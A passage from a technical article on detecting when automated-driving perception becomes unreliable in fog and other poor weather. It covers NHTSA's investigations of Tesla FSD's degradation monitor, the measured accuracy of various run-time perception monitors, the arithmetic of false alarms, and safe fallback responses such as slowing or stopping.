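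Even that may not be enough if the fog begins abruptly. Suppose the stationary car is 150 metres inside a fog bank, and the monitor measures only the air around the vehicle. The first four steps begin at the edge of the fog and take five seconds, in which the vehicle covers 150 metres, so the driver starts braking at the moment of impact. For the vehicle to stop in time, the system would have to recognise the fog at least 75 metres before the vehicle enters it, from the camera image or outside weather data. Fog that thickens gradually over a kilometre allows much more time.

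The driver's three seconds are the least certain part of the budget. A driver may need less time if already watching the road, or far more if looking at a phone. A car that slows down by itself doesn't have to wait for the driver, but it still has to detect the fog.

### The crashes that NHTSA investigated

The most detailed public evidence about a visibility monitor in ordinary use comes from a US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD in privately owned cars is a Level 2 driver assistance system, so the human driver is the fallback.

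NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), describes four crashes that occurred after a Tesla using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly caused an injury. NHTSA wanted to know how well FSD could detect and respond to such conditions. Its first set of questions to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), also concerned FSD's performance in poor visibility.

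By the time NHTSA closed this stage on 18 March 2026, it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), narrows the problem to the failure of FSD's "degradation detection system" to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. The suspected defect is therefore in a run-time monitor.

Tesla introduced this monitor in mid-2021, when it began replacing cameras and radar with cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, where the monitor missed the degradation or alerted the driver too late to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected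 it.

This closely resembles the foggy motorway example, in which only a separate visibility measurement could show that the object list is unreliable. A radar might have given a conflicting reading, but the summary doesn't show that it would have prevented any of the crashes.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

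"Might have affected" is weaker than "would have prevented", since a slightly earlier alert could still have come too late. The analysis also suggests that the update would have made no difference in the other six crashes. NHTSA selected these drives because they ended in crashes, so the sample leaves out every drive in which an alert worked, and three out of nine isn't the update's success rate.

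Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility, which neither summary provides.

NHTSA moved directly to a more thorough stage, engineering analysis EA26002. Its opening summary, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), raises the estimated number of vehicles from 2,410,002 to 3,203,754 and adds six recent incidents for analysis. The summary also extends the concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that point, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

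### The driver as the fallback

One argument in Tesla's favour is that a Level 2 driver is supposed to watch the road constantly. An attentive driver can see the fog without an alert and slow down. On this view, a missed warning removes one layer of protection, and the crashes also involve the driver's failure to supervise.

A driver who can see the fog can't tell how much of the road the cameras can detect. Glare shows this even better, since a sun visor may let the driver see a car that the camera no longer detects. NHTSA thinks drivers in the nine crashes may not have realised that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities, or that they were responsible for intervening.

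Other choices by Tesla may have made supervision less reliable. In 2024 it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, which makes the alert easier to miss when a driver isn't looking at the screen. Topka (2025), the director of NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, warned Tesla in an email that a new function could encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD.

Recognizing poor visibility late would be just as serious in a driverless car, but the evidence about alerts and takeovers applies only when someone is ready to drive.

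### What a regulator wants measured

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests, and much of it would serve as a test plan for any visibility monitor.

| Subject | What NHTSA asks for |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Which ones reduce FSD's abilities, which make it hand over control, and which it cannot recognise |
| Timing | The intervals between the hazard coming into view, recognition, decision, alert and disengagement |
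| Sensor range | Maximum distances for detection and classification in clear air, fog, smoke and glare |
| Speed measurement | Accuracy of relative speed in the same four conditions |
| Monitor accuracy | Correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and the threshold for an alarm |
| Crashes | Alerts during the drive, time from the last alert to the crash, and speed at impact |
| Drivers | Reaction times, and the effect of hand positions and other activities on them |

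The timing questions cover most of the budget above. The clock starts when the fog or other obstruction first comes into view. If it started when the monitor detected the fog, a monitor that took ten seconds to detect it could still appear to respond instantly.

NHTSA could use these intervals and the detection distances to calculate whether a warning could have come in time at a given speed. It also asks for the total distance driven each month in each driving mode, which would help it relate the number of crashes to the amount of driving.

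Asking which conditions the monitor cannot recognise is unusual and useful. Tesla's answer can't cover unknown hazardous scenarios, but it would identify known conditions in which safety depends entirely on the driver noticing the problem.

NHTSA requests separate accuracy figures for two versions of the monitor, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test each one. These requests imply that both versions are learned classifiers, which could themselves fail on unfamiliar conditions, such as dust if the training data contained little of it.

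The letter defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count because wipers and headlights can deal with them, and a camera can compensate for some bright light by changing its exposure. The monitor therefore has to detect the impairment that remains after these measures, not just rain.

False alarms also matter. NHTSA asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

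NHTSA has also asked for the tests and internal discussions behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras.

### Tesla's photon-counting update

Tesla says it has largely overcome glare. In April 2025 an analyst asked how a camera-only car would cope with sun glare, fog and dust. According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk replied that glare "does not blind the camera" because Tesla uses "direct photon count". He also said the system's vision in fog was probably slightly better than an average person's, but he did not address dust.

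A camera chip converts light into electrical charge, and an image signal processor normally turns the resulting values into a picture. Musk says that this processing washes out the image and adds noise, so Tesla's software bypasses it and uses the values from the chip. This could well help, because if a chip records 4,096 levels of brightness and the processed picture has only 256, the original values preserve differences that the picture loses.

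However, the method cannot recover detail lost when a pixel has collected as much charge as it can hold, because the loss occurs before any processing begins. It also cannot restore an outline that fog has completely hidden.

Better perception also doesn't guarantee a better monitor. A threshold chosen for the old images may produce unnecessary alerts if photon counting extends the cameras' range, or too few if the new input makes bad conditions look normal to the classifier. NHTSA has asked whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it introduced photon counting, and which hardware and software versions use it.

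Outsiders can't easily check Tesla's claims. On 22 July 2025, Tesla gave NHTSA a presentation on photon counting that included data from low-visibility situations. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks the agency to withhold the marked details because competitors could benefit from them. Tesla's earlier letter, also titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), seeks permanent confidentiality for marked material that includes Tesla's analysis of how effective FSD is.

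Tesla's public claims have been much less guarded. NHTSA's July letter quotes a company post stating that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". It also quotes Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to someone who had written that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks Tesla whether each statement matches what the system was designed to do and what it has done in testing or on the road.

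Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, individual crashes and false braking. The August deadline still applied to the questions about recognition times, detection distances and the monitor's accuracy. As of early December, there was no sign of published answers, a recall or a decision to close the case. Electrek reports that NHTSA typically completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

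## Monitoring the reliability of learned perception

A visibility monitor might establish that the camera has a clear view of the next 200 metres, but not that the detector has found everything in that view. During development, engineers check for missed objects by comparing the detector's output with labelled images. There are no labels on the road, so a monitor has to rely on indirect signs of error, such as an unusual image, contradictory outputs from two models or odd activity inside a network.

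Missed objects are the hardest errors to catch by scoring detections because "a missed vehicle has no box to score" (*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, 2026).

### Unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution monitors measure how far an input is from the training data. In a common version, developers run the training images through the detector before release and store a list of numbers, h, that summarises each one. While the car is driving, the monitor computes the same list for each new image x and finds the fifth-closest list in its store, h₍₅₎. The score is the distance between the two:

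s(x) = ‖h(x) − h₍₅₎‖

The monitor raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold, which developers might set so that 5% of ordinary images exceed it.

This score measures how unusual an image is, not whether the detector got it wrong. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) used it to look for photographs in which a standard detector had missed a person. On ordinary photographs its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with a miss scores higher than one without, was 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Many of the missed people were presumably small or half hidden in familiar scenes.

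Unfamiliar images can still be usable. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a camera system that finds the runway for a landing aircraft. Their input monitor measures only an image's brightness, saturation, number of edges and variety of pixel values, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training data. They compared it with a monitor of the activations in the system's neural network, which are the intermediate values its layers compute. The activation monitor stores the ranges of values seen during correct detections and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside them.

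Dario and colleagues added three strengths of synthetic fog to 2,212 test images. The table shows their results converted to shares of the images with and without a detection error.

| Fog | Images with an error | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: good images rejected | Activation monitor: errors caught | Activation monitor: good images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
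| Medium | 26% | 76% | 79% | 22% | 12% |
| Heavy | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |

The input monitor detected fog rather than perception errors. In heavy fog, it caught nearly every error because it rejected nearly every image. In light and medium fog, it rejected a larger share of good images than bad ones, so rejecting images at random would have worked slightly better. The activation monitor was about twice as likely to reject a bad image as a good one, but it missed roughly three quarters of the errors.

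Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rate acceptable because such images are rare in practice. That may be reasonable for one landing, but a car that spends an hour in light fog would lose 41% of its good images, and a visibility monitor could have detected the fog anyway.

### Ensembles and repeated sampling

Another approach measures how stable the detector's answer is. Developers can train several networks from different starting points (a deep ensemble), or run one network several times with a random part of it switched off each time (Monte Carlo dropout). If the T runs give confidences p₁ to p_T for the same object, their mean and variance are

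p̄ = (1/T) Σ pₜ and v = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − p̄)².

Suppose five networks give a shape confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 for being a pedestrian. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation, √v, is 0.29. If all five had given 0.6, the mean would be the same but the deviation would be zero, so the monitor would rate the result as more reliable. Suppose instead that fog hides a car and all five networks give it a confidence of 0.02. The deviation is again zero, so the lane looks reliably empty.

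*GroupEnsemble* (2026) includes a test on street images with and without synthetic fog. Fog cut a single network's detection score from 37.8 to 26.1 out of 100. It also raised the calibration error, the average gap between the network's confidence and how often it was right, from 11.8 to 17.1. A deep ensemble lowered that error in fog to 12.1, but its detection score was only 26.4, and it took five times as long per image. Monte Carlo dropout needed less computation but lowered the calibration error only to 14.6. These errors cover only detections with a confidence above 0.3, so they leave out any car that every network missed.

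Ensembles made the confidence values better calibrated without finding many more objects. This improvement may not carry over to busy traffic. In three-dimensional detection, software first has to work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. This is difficult in crowded scenes, where *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) reports that both methods gave mainly overconfident estimates.

### Activity inside the network

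A monitor can also learn which internal patterns tend to accompany a miss. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tried this with a lidar detector in *TRIM*. They computed the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles of each of 640 activation channels, which gives 3,200 numbers per lidar frame. A second, much smaller network learned from labelled drives to tell whether the detector had missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. After training, this network needs only the activations.

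The best version, which used two of the three sets of channels and four successive frames, had an AUROC of 0.704. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. To catch 95% of them, the monitor also had to raise an alarm in 76% of the frames without one. The probability that an alarm was right was therefore

(0.1525 × 0.95) / (0.1525 × 0.95 + 0.8475 × 0.759) ≈ 0.18.

Given an alarm, the probability of a miss rose from 15% to 18%, which hardly justifies braking. Yatbaz and colleagues present the method as an extra signal that takes little compute, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

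They also tested the detector's own confidence as a warning signal, and it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.436. They suggest this is probably because frames with missed objects tend to contain many objects, usually including at least one to which the detector assigns high confidence.

### Disagreement between models and over time

Zimmermann and colleagues had much better results by bringing in a second model. Their monitor compares the detector's activations with the output of DINO, a general image network that learned from unlabelled pictures. Two encoders turn these into lists of 64 numbers, a and b, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

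s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Training raises s for images in which the detector found every person and lowers it for the others. Two unrelated lists of this length are usually almost at right angles, which puts s near zero. The monitor should therefore warn by default when it receives an image that neither its training nor DINO has prepared it for.

This is also the strongest 2026 comparison of monitors in bad weather. It counts missed people directly, and the researchers set each monitor's threshold on ordinary images and kept it unchanged. The percentages below are the share of people the detector found in the images that each monitor accepted.

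| Monitor | Ordinary images | Rain, snow and fog |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| Disagreement between detector and DINO | 84.5% | 71.4% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest training image | 65.1% | 68.3% |
| Unusual correlations between features (GRAM) | 65.4% | 67.8% |
| Unusual directions in the features (ViM) | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Classifier using DINO alone | 69.1% | 65.2% |

The disagreement monitor cut the share of missed people by 57% on ordinary images but by only 16% in bad weather. The out-of-distribution scores were nearly useless on ordinary images and helped a little in bad weather, where unusual inputs and failures are more closely linked. These scores were also at a disadvantage because they were not trained on examples of misses.

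These results are of limited use to a car developer because the test used general photographs rather than driving scenes, and the percentages don't show how many images each monitor rejected. A monitor could score well by rejecting most of the difficult images, but a car still has to act when the images are difficult.

Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, gradually degraded driving images with twelve synthetic effects, including fog, rain and snow, and tested whether monitors would warn before the detector lost 20% of its score. Three measures of image quality and the detector's confidence never did. On a severity scale from 0 to 1, an out-of-distribution score warned 0.19 before that loss, and a network trained on the same effects warned 0.47 before it. However, that network also gave warnings for five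 effects under which the detector never lost 20%, so a cautious threshold explains part of its lead. The lead is measured in severity, so it can't be converted into seconds.

Some end-to-end driving models write out their reasoning along with the path they plan, which gives a monitor another pair of outputs to compare. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), one kind of consistency monitor flagged 5 or 6 of 9 unsafe plans, but also 28 to 44 of 91 safe ones. On a harder set, 5 of the 15 unsafe plans matched their reasoning, so a consistency check could not catch them. Comparing two models fails in the same way when both miss the same object, and the correlated errors that Gottschalk and colleagues measured suggest that this won't be rare.

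Checking consistency over time needs only one model. The monitor stores each object's position and speed, predicts where the object should be in the next frame, and raises an alarm if the detector finds nothing there despite a clear view. For example, a car at 60 metres that gets 3 metres closer per frame should next appear at 57 metres. This check catches flickering detections. Like the simpler rule about vanished cars, it misses objects that the detector has never picked up, as well as any mistake that stays the same from frame to frame.

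### The Connected Dependability Cage

Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, combine a disagreement check and a novelty check in one architecture, which they developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany. Its normal perception path contains several learned models that use different sensors, and each produces its own object list. The *Function Monitor* compares these lists as follows:

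1. It computes a "Safe Zone" around the car from the car's speed, steering angle, braking distance and size.
2. It ignores objects outside that zone, because the sensors have different ranges and a distant mismatch rarely matters.
3. It matches the remaining objects and compares their class, distance and dimensions.
4. If the differences exceed limits from the car's hazard analysis, it raises a flag. A voter then leaves out any model that disagrees with the majority, and the software merges the other lists.

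The *Anomaly Monitor* looks for things that were absent from the training data. It can do this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder that has learned only from familiar scenes tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly, so the average squared difference between the n pixel values xᵢ and their rebuilt versions x̂ᵢ can serve as a score:

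A = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

If the Anomaly Monitor finds something unfamiliar, the car is supposed to switch to a second perception path with no learned model. This path groups neighbouring lidar points into clusters and classifies them using fixed rules about size and shape. It counts a cluster as a vehicle if it fits a suitable rectangle and as a pedestrian if it fits a cylinder. The car can then continue with restrictions or stop. Both monitors also save the sensor data so developers can retrain the models.

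The researchers tried the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a parking lot. In the first test, they placed a box with a picture of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified it as a truck, while the lidar model assigned it no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor flagged the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop. The car had only these two models, too few to form a majority when they disagree, so the voting remains untested.

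In the second test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The Anomaly Monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped and recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the model on that recording, it recognised the person, and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. Because the model had already been trained on this scene, the result is weak evidence that it would recognise other people in other postures. The retraining also removed the emergency stop, so the car would depend on its ordinary planner to brake for the person.

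Aslam and colleagues report "extensive vehicle testing" but describe only these two scenarios and give no error rates. They acknowledge that they have not yet validated the switch to the rule-based lidar path.

### The lidar path in fog

The rule-based path doesn't depend on training data, but it can only cluster points that the lidar has recorded, and a lidar normally records a point only where the returning light forms a clear peak. *Fog-FWL* (2026), a dataset of 7,527 real lidar frames from fog, keeps the whole returning signal. Its analysis found that the usual peak detection discards most of the returns from objects in dense fog. Software that works on the whole signal might recover some of them, but the Cage's second path uses only the recorded points.

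The path could also detect an obstacle that isn't there if the clustering algorithm groups points from nearby fog droplets. A car that returns only a few points might form a cluster too small to satisfy the vehicle rule.

Switching from the camera to lidar would probably fail in dense fog at motorway speed. In Panwar and colleagues' thickest simulated fog, the lidar range was about 36 metres, less than half the stopping distance in the motorway example. The switch would make sense for an unfamiliar object in clear air, which is the case the Cage's designers had in mind. The Function Monitor is no safer in fog, because two empty object lists would count as agreement.

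### Novel objects and bad weather

Fog changes how everything in a scene looks without adding anything new to it, which researchers call a covariate shift. In a semantic shift, the content itself is new. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) accordingly treats monitors for changed conditions separately from detectors of new scenarios.

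Weather may still change an anomaly score, but not in a consistent direction. Snowflakes and wet reflections could raise the autoencoder's score. Dense fog might lower it, because a smooth grey image is easy to compress and rebuild.

Weather can also stop a novelty detector from working. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports tests in which the same change of conditions affected both familiar and new objects. Detectors that relied on the training data dropped to an AUROC of around 0.5, so they could no longer tell the two apart. Both the object detector and the Anomaly Monitor could therefore miss a mattress on a foggy road.

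Worse weather does not always make perception worse. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond the Snowflakes*, found that lidar detection on two winter datasets became more accurate as snowfall increased. Cars in heavier snow returned more lidar points, perhaps because the snow lying on them made them larger and less shiny. Falling snow itself still harmed detection, but a monitor that rated the lidar as less reliable in heavier snow would have been wrong on these drives.

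### A monitor with readable rules

Most of these scores give an engineer no reason for an alarm. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a monitor from rules that a person can read. Its input is a list of conditions, o, made up of the weather, the type of road and the time of day, along with measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. The software sorts similar conditions into groups, each with a typical example p. Membership of a group is "fuzzy", meaning that it is a matter of degree:

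μ = 1 / (1 + ‖o − p‖² / σ²)

Here σ describes how spread out the group is. Conditions identical to the example have a membership of 1, and conditions at a distance of σ from it have 0.5. Each group has a rule, which might amount to "if the road is like this dark city street, expect the detector to miss something".

Salvi and colleagues took 10,000 road images from the BDD100K dataset and removed those with undefined labels, which left 6,127 for learning and 2,626 for testing. The monitor formed ten groups for a standard camera detector, and two of them predicted misses: a dark, low-contrast city street on a clear night and a city street under an overcast daytime sky. A snowy street by day counted as reliable. The researchers turned the groups into a written ODD that excludes the two unreliable ones. Its list of permitted weather includes snow but not rain or fog.

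They then tested the rules as a run-time monitor within that ODD, which covered 87% of the test images, and compared the monitor with three other classifiers and with random alarms. All values in the table are percentages of the images tested. A dangerous miss is one that would lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead.

| Monitor | Misses caught | False alarms | Dangerous misses caught | False alarms when looking for dangerous misses |
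|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2 | 23.6 | 0.15 | 43.1 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.5 | 20.8 | 0.22 | 39.1 |
| Decision tree | 19.3 | 20.6 | 0.11 | 39.6 |
| Neural network | 3.3 | 5.0 | 0.48 | 76.9 |
| Fuzzy rules | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.00 | 3.2 |

These numbers don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than its competitors did. It caught fewer misses than any other monitor, including the random one, and no dangerous misses at all. It had few false alarms because it raised few alarms. Salvi and colleagues argue that the ODD had already removed the worst conditions and left little to gain, but the detector missed at least one object in about 41% of the remaining images.

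The ranking for dangerous misses is weak evidence because the test images contained only about 11 such misses. The rules look more useful for writing an ODD, where an engineer can inspect and challenge them, than for raising alarms on the road.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Rare failures make false alarms a problem even for a monitor far better than any of these. Suppose perception is unreliable in one second out of 10,000. A monitor judges every second, catches 95% of the unreliable ones and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Ten hours of driving contain 36,000 seconds, of which 3.6 are unreliable, so the monitor gives

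3.6 × 0.95 ≈ 3 true alarms and

35,996.4 × 0.01 ≈ 360 false alarms.

A monitor that judges perception once per second, with a 1% false-alarm rate, raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, far too often for the car to brake each time. Fewer than 1% of its alarms are true. Better sensitivity would hardly help, because catching every unreliable second would add only about 0.2 true alarms in ten hours of driving. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

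The same monitor is much more useful when failures are common. If perception in fog is unreliable in one second out of ten, an hour of fog contains 360 unreliable seconds, and the monitor gives 342 true alarms and 32 false ones. A car should then respond immediately to an alarm that it should mostly ignore on a clear day, and a visibility monitor could detect which condition applies. However, the false-alarm rate may not stay at 1%. In heavy fog, the runway input monitor rejected 94% of the good images.

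Developers can't avoid the trade-off by making the detector itself more sensitive. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) kept missed objects to within 20% in each condition they tested, but this produced between 1.6 and 117 false detections per image.

### What several seconds can recover

Repeated readings can separate a real problem from noise. Suppose the car reacts only after alarms in three successive seconds. If false alarms are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, and this would happen about 0.04 times in ten hours. The car would still react to three seconds of unreliable perception with a probability of 0.95³ ≈ 0.86.

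In practice, false alarms cluster in time just as a detector's misses do, because an odd shadow or a dirty lorry is often still there a second later. If another false alarm follows each one 80% of the time, the 360 false alarms come in about 72 runs, and

72 × 0.8² ≈ 46

of these runs last at least three seconds. The car would make 46 unnecessary reactions in ten hours instead of almost none. It would also miss every unreliable spell shorter than three seconds. For longer ones it would react after travelling 90 metres at 108 km/h, which is more than its stopping distance.

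Experiments by Yatbaz and colleagues suggest a similarly modest gain. When the monitor used activations from all three sets of channels, extending its input from one frame to eight, spanning 3.5 seconds, raised its AUROC from 0.679 to 0.697 and lowered its false-alarm rate at 95% sensitivity from 83% to 77%.

Observing for longer helps only when the frames contain some evidence, such as a faint shape that the detector picks up in one frame out of three. If fog makes a lane look empty, a hundred images of it are no better than one. Adding other signals has the same limit if they all come from one camera, as novelty scores, ensembles and activations usually do. The hidden car will eventually appear in some frame, but in the motorway example it appears 25 metres too late.

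## Choosing a safe response once a limit is detected

A car that slows down as soon as visibility drops needs less road to stop, so it doesn't have to detect a stationary vehicle any earlier. An alarm is useful only if it leads to a response that suits the hazard, and a response that works in fog can be useless in a flood.

| Response | Helps when | Can go wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Detection range or grip has shrunk | The hazard is dangerous at any speed, like deep water |
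| Widen the gap | The car is following a vehicle it can track | An undetected obstacle is in the lane |
| Rely on other sensors | The weather affects only one kind | The same weather degrades the others |
| Reroute | The hazard is local and mapped | Other streets are flooding too |
| Hand over to a human | An attentive driver has several seconds | Nobody is in the driver's seat |
| Stop at the roadside | The edge of the road is clear and visible | Snow hides the edge or water collects there |
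| Stop in the lane | Moving any further would be worse | Drivers behind can't see the car or can't brake |
| Ask for remote help | The connection works and few cars need help | A storm strands many cars at once |
| Withdraw the fleet | A forecast gives several hours' notice | Flooding is sudden or very local |

### The highest speed at which the car can stop

A car that reacts after a delay t and then brakes at a constant rate a covers

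vt + v² / (2a)

before it stops from speed v. This distance must not exceed the detection range d. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the car can stop in time:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

With a range of 50 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking of 3 metres per second squared, this is

−1.5 + √(2.25 + 300) ≈ 15.9 metres per second, or about 57 km/h.

If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, it can drive at up to about 78 km/h. Without the delay, the formula gives about 88 km/h, slightly above the 86 km/h limit in the motorway example because that example left 2 metres to spare. The table gives the highest speed in km/h for other ranges, also with a half-second delay.

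| Detection range | Braking at 1 m/s² (ice) | Braking at 3 m/s² | Braking at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 21 | 34 | 46 |
| 50 m | 34 | 57 | 78 |
| 100 m | 49 | 83 | 114 |

The formula gives a safe speed only if its inputs are accurate. If the range is 50 metres give or take 15, using the lower figure of 35 metres reduces the speed from 57 to 47 km/h. With the full 50 metres, a detector that misses the first five frames at ten frames a second adds another half second of delay, which reduces the speed from 57 to 52 km/h. The formula also assumes that the obstacle is stationary. On a road too narrow for two cars to pass, an oncoming driver needs room to stop as well. If each car gets half of the 50 metres, the limit is 39 km/h.

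### Other ways to keep driving

In a degraded mode, a vehicle keeps driving under tighter limits. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, cite two proposals for defining such modes in advance. One shrinks the ODD while the vehicle is driving, so a car with reduced abilities can continue within narrower limits. The other defines small extra domains for infrequent conditions, such as freezing weather, in which the car drives more slowly.

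Most degraded modes include a larger gap to the vehicle ahead, but the right size depends on how quickly that vehicle might stop. Suppose both vehicles travel at 57 km/h. If the one ahead can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the automated car at only 3, the car needs a gap of about 29 metres, including its half-second delay. But if the vehicle ahead hits something hidden in the fog, it stops almost at once, and the car needs its full stopping distance of about 50 metres. The tail lights of the vehicle ahead may not be visible through fog at that distance, so the car may be unable to follow them safely.

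If fog shortens the camera's range but not the radar's, the car could use the radar's range in the formula and drive faster. That is safe only if the radar reliably detects everything the car might have to stop for, including pedestrians, who reflect radio waves much more weakly than a lorry. Otherwise, the car should still base its speed on the camera's shorter range.

Rerouting avoids a hazard, provided its location is known and the car can still turn off before reaching it. Even an alert driver needs several seconds to take over from the system, so the car should slow down in the meantime.

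### Why stopping can be dangerous

Stopping is usually a good response to a fault such as a failed camera, because the problem is inside the car, drivers behind can see the car and brake normally, and the place where it stops is no more dangerous than before. In fog, ice or floodwater, all of these conditions can fail.

Suppose the car in the motorway example stops in its lane because of fog. The driver behind is travelling at 108 km/h, first sees the car from 50 metres away and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver covers 45 metres before braking and hits the car at about 104 km/h. If the car instead continues at 78 km/h, the gap closes at only about 8 metres per second, and it shrinks by only 18 metres before the driver matches the car's speed.

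On ice, a driver who clearly sees a stopped car may still hit it. A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and decelerating at 1 metre per second squared needs 96 metres to stop. The automated car may also slide as it brakes, so it may not stop at the planned point.

Rising water can make a good stopping place dangerous. If the water is 10 centimetres deep and rises by 2 centimetres a minute, it will be 30 centimetres deep after ten minutes, which can be enough to carry away a small car if the water is flowing. The roadside is often the worst place to wait, because many roads slope towards the kerb to drain rain off the middle.

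A minimal risk condition is not always safe. Kröger and Brettin describe it as the state with the least risk in the current situation, which may still be too much risk to accept. They list nearly 30 reasons why a car might perform a minimal risk manoeuvre to reach this state, including local fog banks, flash ice and flooding. On a motorway, they consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop and a traffic lane usually unsafe. Their conclusions are expert judgements. They worked through five of the reasons in brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and their reported findings concern technical failures, such as a lost power supply, more than weather.

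*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers. In it, a remotely driven car lost its connection on a city street and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. After varying the braking rate and the other driver's reaction time, the researchers concluded that straight-line braking could be considered unsafe. Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that a car can't minimise risk without analysing its surroundings, so a car that simply brakes may reach a minimal risk condition only by luck.

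### How long the car has to wait

The risk of stopping also depends on how long the car stays stopped. In a made-up example, a car stopped in a foggy lane has a 0.1% chance of being hit each minute, and help takes 30 minutes to arrive, so the total risk is about 3%. Driving to an exit 400 metres ahead at 30 km/h would take 48 seconds. Even if moving is four times as risky per minute, the total risk would be only about 0.3%. A planner that compares only the risk over the next few seconds would stop the car here, even though driving to the exit is safer.

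European rules can make the wait longer. According to Kröger and Brettin, a fully automated vehicle in the EU may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause is gone. A vehicle may meet this requirement within minutes if its computer only needs a reboot, but fog may keep it waiting all morning. The rules give no detailed procedure for a vehicle whose problem persists.

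Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car should perhaps not drive in places where its only fallback would leave it in unacceptable danger. By this standard, a long bridge with no shoulder would be outside the ODD whenever fog was likely, even if the car could normally cross it. This would prevent some dangerous stops but also keep cars off roads where they would rarely need the fallback.

### Help from a remote operator

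A remote operator can either advise the driving software, for example by marking a path for it to follow, or drive the car directly. Both methods can resolve a situation that the software can't interpret. But Kröger and Brettin point out that the operator depends mainly on data from the car's own sensors. If fog obscures the camera's view, it obscures the operator's view too.

Brettin and colleagues describe a car that requests a remote operator's help to get through a construction site outside its ODD. If the connection drops halfway, the operator can't control the car, and the driving software was never designed to stop safely there. They propose allowing remote operation only where a dedicated system on the car can still bring it to a minimal risk condition by itself. This removes the need to prove that the radio link will never fail, but it rules out remote help in some of the places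 where cars most need it.

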